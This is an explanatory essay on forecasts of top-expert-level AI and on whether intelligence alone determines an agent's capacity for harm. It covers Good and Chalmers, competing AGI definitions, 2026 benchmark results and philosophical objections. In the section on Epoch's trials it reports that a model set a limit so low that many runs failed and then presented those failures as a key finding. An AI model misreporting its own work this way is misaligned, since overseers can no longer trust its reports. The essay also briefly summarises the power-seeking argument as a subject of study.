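# Will AI match the smartest humans within centuries, and does intelligence decide how much harm it can do?

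## The two questions and the argument behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do work that takes intelligence when people do it and to the field that builds them. Much of the worry about AI's future rests on two claims. The first is that within centuries, people will probably build AI that matches or beats the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. The second is that an agent's intelligence, by itself, determines how much harm the agent can do. Writers often fail to separate the two claims, so they treat a reason to expect very intelligent machines as a reason to expect very dangerous ones.

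An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training is the process that sets those numbers. A computer runs the model on many examples or tasks and keeps adjusting the numbers so that the results score a little better. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, which in practice means paying for chips, electricity and time. In AI research, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In the power claim, "agent" has its older, wider meaning, which also includes people, companies and states.

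The forecast is about top-expert-level AI. This level is higher than human-level AI, which does nearly all cognitive work about as well as a typical competent professional, but lower than superintelligence, which is far beyond the best humans in practically every cognitive field.

The power claim concerns an agent's capacity to cause harm, meaning the greatest harm it could cause if it tried, given its mind, means and circumstances. Write H for that capacity, I for intelligence, M for means and C for circumstances. Almost everyone would agree that H depends on all three, so H = f(I, M, C). Read strictly, the power claim is that H depends on intelligence alone, so H = f(I). Two equally intelligent agents would then have the same capacity for harm. This is plainly false of people, because a head of state who can order a nuclear strike can kill far more of them than an equally intelligent prisoner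 can. In the looser version, which is the one worth debating, means and circumstances matter today, but a sufficiently intelligent agent can acquire the means and change the circumstances, so intelligence ultimately determines how much harm it can do.

Neither claim implies the other. The forecast concerns what people will build and by when, and it could come true of machines that never get near a weapon. The power claim concerns a relation between two properties of an agent, and one could test it on human beings in a world without computers. All four combinations are coherent:

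- **AI comes, and intelligence is decisive:** the machines become the most dangerous agents on Earth simply by being the cleverest.
- **AI comes, but intelligence is not decisive:** the machines out-think everyone, and what they can wreck depends on the laboratories, money and permissions within their reach.
- **AI does not come, and intelligence is decisive:** the most dangerous agents are the cleverest people.
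- **AI does not come, and intelligence is not decisive:** danger follows weapons, numbers and opportunity, and quite ordinary minds may do the worst of it.

A world without AI at the level of top experts is therefore not automatically safe. If means and circumstances matter as much as intelligence, people or mediocre machines might bring down a civilisation even if the smartest machines are centuries away. The philosopher Daniel Dennett made a similar complaint on the website Edge. He thinks alarm about superintelligent machines distracts from a nearer disaster that could happen without any further theoretical breakthroughs.

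### Good's argument of 1965

The two claims have been paired since at least 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

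This argument depends mostly on Good's definition of the machine as one that surpasses people at everything intellectual, which includes design. He has to argue separately that somebody will build the first one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. In reply, Good granted that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

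He wrongly forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist within the twentieth century. His guesses about its design were more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with high linguistic ability that would learn partly through positive and negative reinforcement, which roughly describes today's leading models.

Good concluded that the machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quoted the passage but put a full stop before this condition. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, opened a journal symposium on Chalmers's article with the same shortened quotation. The power claim begins with the missing clause, where Good turns from what the machine could invent to whether people could control it. Yet Good began the paper by asserting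 that human survival depends on building such a machine early. To estimate its worth, he started from an economist's figure of at least 100,000 million pounds for the value of John Maynard Keynes to the world. He suggested that a million times as much might not be extravagant, but admitted that "the sign is uncertain".

### Where "within centuries" comes from

Chalmers broke Good's argument into steps, using "AI" for artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, "AI+" for intelligence greater than the most intelligent human's, and "AI++" for intelligence as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His version has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that keeps intelligent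 systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

The phrase "within centuries" comes from Chalmers, who stipulated it as the meaning of "before long" and added that the precise values are not too important. Strictly, it applies to machines at the level of an average human. In his argument, machines beyond the smartest human come "soon after" that, which he stipulated as "within decades", and superintelligence comes "soon after" them. He counted the total as still within centuries, read loosely enough to allow an extra century or so. The usual form of the forecast is therefore a reasonable paraphrase of his first two premises.

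The claim that AI will match the smartest humans does not depend on the third premise, though Good's intelligence explosion does. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the one before, will approach a limit. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions require every step to be at least some fixed size, but he conceded that a critic may then ask whether steps of that size will keep coming. That is a legitimate question about superintelligence, but a machine could match the best human mathematicians, engineers and strategists even if progress stopped there for good.

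Chalmers spoke of centuries rather than decades because he wanted a claim that was conservative but still interesting. He listed Good's date of 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 for a singularity (Chalmers's word for the intelligence explosion), and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2030 for human-level AI. Some of these forecasters had extrapolated the growth of computing hardware, but Chalmers thought the main obstacle was software. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. Good had given similar odds for ultraintelligence in the twentieth century.

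In his 2012 reply, Chalmers gave a rough timetable for reaching human-level AI by copying the human brain in software. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections, another century for whatever structure remained, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these figures seat-of-the-pants estimates. They weaken the objection that existing AI is far from human level. That distance may count against a forecast of years or decades, but it counts much less against one of three hundred years.

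The economist Robin Hanson thought that this made the claim too easy. In the blog post *When Is “Soon”?*, he compared Chalmers's wording with Yudkowsky's far more specific scenario, in which a single machine in a basement grows over a weekend until it can take over the world. According to Chalmers, Hanson also argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would produce vast increases in intelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that scores rising by three points a decade would rise by 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people cleverer than anyone now alive, but not minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a mouse's.

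The more serious gap lies between "absent defeaters" and "likely". Chalmers concluded that AI will come if nothing of a certain kind prevents it. To say that it is likely to come, one also needs a view on how likely prevention is. If we treat a defeater as permanent, the relation is

P(AI within centuries) = P(no defeater) × P(AI within centuries, given no defeater).

Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of the conditional claim and gives civilisation a 70 per cent chance of avoiding every defeater. They should then put the forecast at 63 per cent. Two people who agree entirely about the technology can still make different forecasts because they disagree about war or politics.

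### From cleverness to power

Chalmers's explicit argument is only about intelligence. He brings in power when he explains why the subject matters. An intelligence explosion, he writes, might bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, but it might also bring an end to the human race, an arms race of warring machines, or "the power to destroy the planet". He offers this list as a reason to study the question and does not argue that greater intelligence would confer such power. Later he remarks that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent. That may well be right, but outputs transform the world only when something or someone acts on them, and the power claim does not cover how readily that happens.

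An agent may also be able to do great harm without wanting to, or want to without being able. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. One of them, the Problem of Power-Seeking, is that under certain assumptions advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals. That argument is about what such systems would do, while the power claim is about what they could do.

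In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (2012), the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested, in Chalmers's summary, that people may destroy themselves by disease, environmental damage or weapons before any singularity arrives. Chalmers treated this as a possible defeater, and his conclusion holds only if there are no defeaters. It is a bigger problem for the power claim, because none of these dangers requires greater-than-human intelligence.

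### What "destroy the planet" could mean

The phrase covers at least four different outcomes. Someone might break up the Earth, scattering its matter too widely for gravity to pull it back together. Someone might ruin the biosphere, killing most species or removing the conditions they need to live. Extinction, in discussions of human survival, means the death of every human being. Catastrophe means the death of a large share of humanity or the collapse of civilisation. Some of these can happen without others. A disease that infects only humans could cause extinction and leave the forests thriving, and a civilisation could collapse while millions of survivors went on farming.

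Breaking up the Earth can be set aside by calculation. The least energy that will do it is the planet's gravitational binding energy. Imagine peeling the Earth away in thin shells, from the surface inward, and carrying each shell off to a great distance. Lifting a shell of mass dm from a remaining ball of mass m and radius r takes energy G·m·dm/r, where G is the gravitational constant. Adding up the shells, for a ball of uniform density with total mass M and radius R, gives

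U = 3GM² / (5R).

With M = 5.97 × 10²⁴ kilograms and R = 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, U is about 2.2 × 10³² joules. The real Earth is denser toward the centre, which raises the figure to about 2.5 × 10³² joules.

Nuclear arsenals are the largest destructive force that people have assembled. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 9,745 warheads available for use at the start of 2026, with a combined yield of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. At 15 kilotons of TNT each, that is about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ joules. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count about 12,187 warheads, including retired ones awaiting dismantlement. If the retired warheads are as powerful on average as the rest, the total is about 10¹⁹ joules. The binding energy is more than twenty trillion times larger.

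Ingenuity can't reduce the energy required, because the binding energy is the minimum for any method. An agent that captured all the sunlight falling on the Earth would need about forty million years to collect enough. Capturing the Sun's entire output would take only about a week, but would require an industry on the scale of the solar system, which nobody who worries about the next few centuries has in mind.

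Energy is a poor guide to the other three outcomes. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released roughly ten thousand times the energy of today's nuclear arsenals, or more, and life recovered. A pandemic virus releases almost no energy and can kill millions of people. An agent's ability to cause these outcomes depends on whether it can obtain the pathogen or the warheads, and whether anyone can stop it.

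## What counts as matching the smartest humans

Whether AI has matched the smartest humans depends on which humans it is compared with, on what work and at what cost. Forecasters have made these choices very differently, so a machine could pass one of their tests while failing another badly.

### One person, the best in each field, or an organisation

The phrase "as smart as the smartest human" suggests a comparison with one person. John von Neumann, for example, was a Hungarian-American mathematician who also did important work in physics, economics and computing. A machine that matched him would have to be superb at mathematics, but it would not need to be better than he was at tax law or poetry. Chalmers's AI+, the level beyond the most intelligent human, also suggests a comparison with one person.

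Comparing a machine with the best person in each field sets a much higher bar. Write s(p, f) for how well person p does in field f, and a(f) for how well the machine does. The machine matches person p if a(f) ≥ s(p, f) in every field. It matches the best in each field if

a(f) ≥ the highest s(p, f) of any person p, in every field f.

No human has ever come close to matching the best people in every field. The definition of top-expert-level AI softens this condition from "every field" to "nearly all cognitive work". The forecast is therefore about a machine with superhuman breadth, even if it never proves a theorem that the best mathematician couldn't.

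Matching an organisation is different from matching one person. A research institute pools the skills of many people, pursues many lines of work at once and keeps its records for decades. Thousands of cheap copies of a good machine might outproduce an institute, while a single brilliant machine that cost too much to copy might not.

Many writers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that can do almost everything people do with their minds, but they disagree about whom to compare it with. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues chose the abilities that well-educated individuals often have, rather than the combined knowledge of all such people. They describe this as a definition of "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". This standard is well below the level of the best expert in each field.

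### The forecasters' definitions

The most widely quoted definitions come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore any advantage that comes from merely being human, as in jury service, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The definition covers every task, so it includes plumbing and surgery as well as mathematics. It also requires the machine to be cheaper than the worker, so a machine that did every task better but cost ten times the worker's wage would not qualify.

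Other questions concerned the full automation of labour, which arrives when unaided machines can carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts put this about 70 years later than high-level machine intelligence, even though it seems to require no more. If machines can do every task, they can presumably do any job made up of tasks, so full automation should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given year.

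Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have thought of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, or may have pictured employers actually adopting the machines, despite the instructions. The questions were also set up differently. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. They were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks. 80,000 Hours, in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, also guesses that respondents imagined a few people still working as, say, priests. Whatever the explanation, forecasts under either definition partly reflect what the wording brought to mind.

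*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses a milder definition. Machines had to be "collectively" better than the median paid worker at more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks, which the survey took from a United States government database of occupations. The word "collectively" means that a thousand specialised programs could qualify together even if none of them could do more than one job.

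The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters who answer regular surveys. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) excludes physical work from its definition of AGI, which is a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The panel itself decides whether the definition has been met, since the question is whether more than half its members will agree that such a system exists.

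A footnote to the same article describes this as outperforming "the top human performance", which overstates it. In a profession of 100,000 people, 10,000 are above the 90th percentile. A system could pass the LEAP test in mathematics and still be far worse than the best mathematicians.

Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of its users, takes another approach. Its question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, concerns a single unified system that meets four conditions:

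- It reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with the machine and with people, and try hard to tell which is which.
- Given suitable robotic hands and written instructions, it assembles a detailed model kit of a Ferrari racing car.
- It answers at least 90 per cent of questions correctly on average, and at least 75 per cent in every subject, on a large set of multiple-choice exams.
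- It solves at least 90 per cent of a set of programming problems of the kind that employers use in job interviews, at the first attempt.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, considers these four conditions both too strict and too loose. The model car condition makes the date depend on robotics, which lags behind the rest of AI. But none of the conditions requires a system to carry out a long project or have a new scientific idea, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The conditions also don't include any comparison with top experts.

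The *AI Futures Model* (2025), by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, comes closest to the level in question here. It defines a Top-Expert-Dominating AI as one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To make this testable, the group imagines giving the system the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. It only has to do any tenth of them at once, and it can use half the country's AI computing power to do so, which is a far looser cost limit than LEAP's.

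The practical test is probably easier to meet than the definition, because a machine could automate a job by doing it as well as the people who now hold it, most of whom are not top experts. The group's other main milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is narrower because it covers only research on AI software, but it compares the machine with a whole staff. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and keep the AI than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.

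### The uneven abilities of AI in late 2026

In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The question is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive a fluid's speed to infinity. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute matters for definitions that require "unaided" machines, but it does not affect the proof.

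Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours makes 880,000 agent-hours, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The system worked more like a very large institute than like von Neumann, and the result doesn't show that one agent could have done it alone.

The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had expected robots to fold laundry well before AI solved a long-standing problem of this kind. They expected laundry folding within ten years and put the solution 27 years away, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks. As late as 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave only a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the prize problems by 2040.

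Language models still struggle with some household chores when they control a simulated robot. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks, kept its notes and code, and then faced ten new scenes per task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, with perfect scores at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

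Even so, robot control is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks, across five benchmarks, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 per cent of the time. That share rose from 25 to 43 per cent in three months.

Office work falls between the prize problem and the laundry in difficulty for AI. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. As the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains, human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's and count the share that are at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic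 reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Despite this rapid rise, a paying client would still have reason to prefer the professional's version of most projects.

The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 per cent of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. These scores make the models sound closer to success than they were. In an earlier round, the leading models scored 65 per cent, yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In one case, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of its experimental runs could not return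 an answer, then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

But "none on any task" is a little harsher than the evidence warrants. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. If Epoch drops each task once a model masters it, the number of tasks passed will stay near zero however good the models become. Epoch's employees may also be better at this work than the typical professional, so a model could fail these tasks and still be at human level.

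In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. He found the first version accurate but joyless, and the second a childish game. The model fixed each fault within minutes of being told about it, but had noticed neither on its own. Mollick defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that definition.

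### Which definitions these systems meet

| Definition | Late 2026 | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Fail | It covers every task, including laundry and dishes |
| Full automation of labour | Fail | It covers every occupation, including manual ones |
| Median worker, machines taken together (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | Probably fail | Physical tasks very likely make up more than a tenth of the list |
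| LEAP's AGI | Fail | No model did Epoch's desk-based research to an employee's standard |
| Metaculus's four conditions | Fail | The robot condition; the Turing test is unclear, and models probably pass the exams and the programming |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Fail for public models, unclear for unreleased ones | Public models failed Epoch's research tasks; companies keep stronger models to themselves |
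| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Fail | The best agent matched a professional on 41 per cent of freelance projects |
| Well-educated individual (*A Definition of AGI*) | Unclear | The 2026 results measure work, and this definition measures basic mental abilities |

The verdict on high-level machine intelligence is one of the firmer ones, because its definition covers every task and a single counterexample is enough to rule it out. The surveys are about feasibility, though, and for individual tasks Grace and colleagues called something feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build it within a year. A released model's failure at a task therefore doesn't quite prove that the task is infeasible. But it is very unlikely that any laboratory could replace every electrician and surgeon by the end of 2027.

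The verdict on Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a similar weakness, because nobody gave Claude Fable 5.2 a technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The 41 per cent may therefore understate what it could do with them. Lifland and colleagues nonetheless treat both of their group's milestones as unmet, though they now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Metaculus's question was also still open in December 2026, with a current estimate of April 2030.

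People who say that AGI has already arrived are usually using a looser definition. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived when the company launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's 2018 charter, as quoted by METR, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether any system meets that definition depends on whether "work" includes manual labour and how much supervision "highly autonomous" allows. I expect most employers would say that no system meets it on the ordinary reading.

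AI's record against the best person in each field is mixed. There is a good case that it already matches the best research mathematicians, since OpenAI's agents solved a problem that no one who had published on it had been able to solve. In graphic design, research planning and literary judgement, the same generation of models falls short of competent professionals. The record against organisations is also mixed, since AI outdid every mathematics department in the world on one problem but could not take over the work of a single research group.

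### Whether intelligence has one scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. In his view, squirrels, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale, so there is no overall human level for machines to match or pass.

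The models of 2026 support Kelly in one respect, because models with similar overall scores can differ in particular skills. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tie on the index but scored 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so the index was little help in choosing between them for that work.

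The phrase "smarter than humans" can still have a meaning. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave two replies to Kelly. The first was that a machine could exceed human abilities in every relevant dimension, and would then be smarter than humans even by Kelly's standard. This is the condition a(f) ≥ s(p, f) again. A system that is better in every field is better however one weighs the fields. The weights matter only when each side is ahead in some fields, as is the case now. Definitions that count tasks or jobs therefore do not need a scale of intelligence, although "nearly all" and "90 per cent" leave room to argue about which failures to excuse.

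Russell's second reply was that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's argument people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell called this "cold comfort to the chimpanzees", which survive only because people allow it. The example answers Kelly well, because it shows that a species can be behind in one dimension and still have an overwhelming overall advantage. It is weaker evidence that the advantage comes from intelligence alone. People also have tools, thousands of years of accumulated knowledge and far greater numbers, and a lone human without any of these would not rule over many chimpanzees.

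A system meets a definition that covers nearly all cognitive work only when its weakest abilities reach the required level. If AI's strengths and weaknesses remain anything like they are today, then by the time its judgement and taste match those of the best humans, it will probably be far better at mathematics than the best mathematicians. The first top-expert-level AI would then already be superhuman in many fields. A system could also become dangerous in one field, such as breaking into computer networks, while still failing every test in the table.

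## Whether such AI is possible and what could prevent it

No system has yet reached top-expert level, so the case that people can build one must rest partly on argument. Chalmers gave two arguments. One is that people could copy the human brain in software. The other is that evolution made brains without foresight, so engineers should be able to make something as good.

### Copying the brain

Chalmers uses "emulation" for a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. His argument has three premises:

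1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of the heart or the liver do. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. A system that did the work of top experts would be top-expert-level AI even if it had no mind. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could duplicate human behaviour without having a mind, and they may be right.

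The second premise is the doubtful one. Chalmers supports it by saying that we can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, and that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. The first point is about what is possible with enough computing power, not when anyone will have it. The second describes a trend without giving its speed. Someone could therefore accept that the brain is a machine and that emulation is possible, and still not expect it before the year 4000.

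Chalmers admits that better emulation does not produce greater intelligence, since a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Emulation could still match the smartest humans, because people could choose whose brains to copy. One emulated mathematician would not also be a top lawyer, but a few thousand emulated experts working together would cover nearly all cognitive work.

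### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine can equal the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended a similar view. Both relied on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set S of mechanical rules that can prove enough statements about arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that amounts to "S does not prove this sentence". S cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, whichever machine S describes, and so can do something that the machine can't.

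The usual reply is that the mathematician has shown only that *if* S is consistent, then G is true. S can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that S is consistent, and nobody could know this about a set of rules as complicated as a brain's.

Chalmers also has a reply that works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he allows that the brain is a mechanical system. Engineers could then, in principle, build devices that exploit the same processes. Chalmers replies similarly to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. Even if Dreyfus is right, the brain may still be another kind of machine, such as a neural network, the type of system used in today's language models.

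Even if it is correct, the Gödelian objection would do little to weaken the forecast. It gives, for each machine, a particular sentence that the machine can't prove, while the forecast is about nearly all cognitive work. Any such limit would also probably appear first in mathematics, where programs running on ordinary chips have done best.

Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that the brain runs partly on something non-physical that nobody could copy. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

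### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capability of a complex dynamic system, and no one can model such a system in a way that lets it run on a computer. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, lists several features that make a system complex in their sense. Such a system has a steady source of energy that keeps it from settling into equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings keeps changing, and it is chaotic, so tiny initial differences can grow large.

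*Your Book Review* condenses the argument into four steps. The first, and weakest, is that building such an AI requires emulating the kind of system that produces human intelligence. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, although nobody had modelled the champion's brain. Engineers who train language models don't start with a model of a brain either.

The argument is a more serious threat to Chalmers's emulation route, but chaos alone does not block that route. Forecasters can't predict the weather on a particular day two months ahead, yet their simulations still produce realistic storms. Similarly, a brain emulation would only have to think as well as the original brain, not have the same thoughts.

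Simon notes that Landgrebe and Smith also apply the argument to the complex systems in a machine's environment. But people can't fully model those systems either, and the forecast is only that machines will do as well as the best people.

Rapaport (2023) replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that the book shows at most that such AI is impossible in practice with current mathematical techniques. This limit is a weak objection to a forecast that allows centuries for finding new techniques.

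### Whether machines can learn to be human-like

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, grant that human-like AI is possible in principle but argue that it is infeasible in practice. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect as many perfect examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her goal is a program A, within some size limit, that does slightly better than chance:

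Pr[A(s) is in B(s)] ≥ |B(s)| / |B| + ε(n).

Here B(s) is the set of things a person might do in situation s, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and n is the length of the description of s. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this modest task is intractable, meaning the time and data required grow astronomically as situations become more complex. Their proof uses an artificial puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver sees examples of inputs and outputs and must say whether a short, fast program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the puzzle's examples, test the resulting program on fresh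 ones, and answer that a perfect program exists if hers beat chance. That would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this proof. A method for learning human behaviour has to work only on human behaviour, but the puzzle's examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including one scrambled by a cryptographic code. Dr Ingenia's method might therefore learn human behaviour and fail on the puzzle without any contradiction. If her method has to work on every pattern, the proof holds but shows only that some patterns are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

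Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that computers can't learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although they do, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The mistake is to infer that one problem is hard because it belongs to a class that is hard in general. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar point about mathematical proof. Finding proofs is provably hard in general, across infinitely many cases, but proving a particular theorem may still be feasible. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is an example.

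Guerzhoy's objection looks decisive against the proof as it stands, though he does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. The forecast does not depend on whether it is, because it concerns the quality of a machine's work, not the resemblance to a person that the theorem addresses. A machine could match the best mathematicians even if it found proofs in a way no human would.

### The argument from evolution

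Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence by mechanical means, without being able to plan ahead. People can plan ahead, so he concludes that they can produce AI before long. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to the history of flight, in which birds and bats showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aeroplanes.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine two ways evolution might inform the engineering of AI. The more literal one is to rerun evolution on a computer. They estimate that all living animals together have about 10²⁵ neurons, roughly a tenth of them in insects. Simulating that many neurons over a billion years of evolution in a one-year run would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second. (Their own inputs seem to put the lower figure nearer 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer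 at the time could perform 10¹⁶.

Computing power was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, so they concluded that even another century of such growth would not close the gap. At that rate, reaching 10³⁴ calculations per second would take about 120 years and reaching 10⁴⁴ about 190, both still "within centuries". But energy is an obstacle at the upper end. An ordinary chip must use at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase a bit at room temperature. If each calculation erases just one bit, 10⁴⁴ calculations per second would need more than a million times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

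A deliberate search for intelligence could take far less computation than simulating evolution, because evolution was not directed at intelligence and much of it went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

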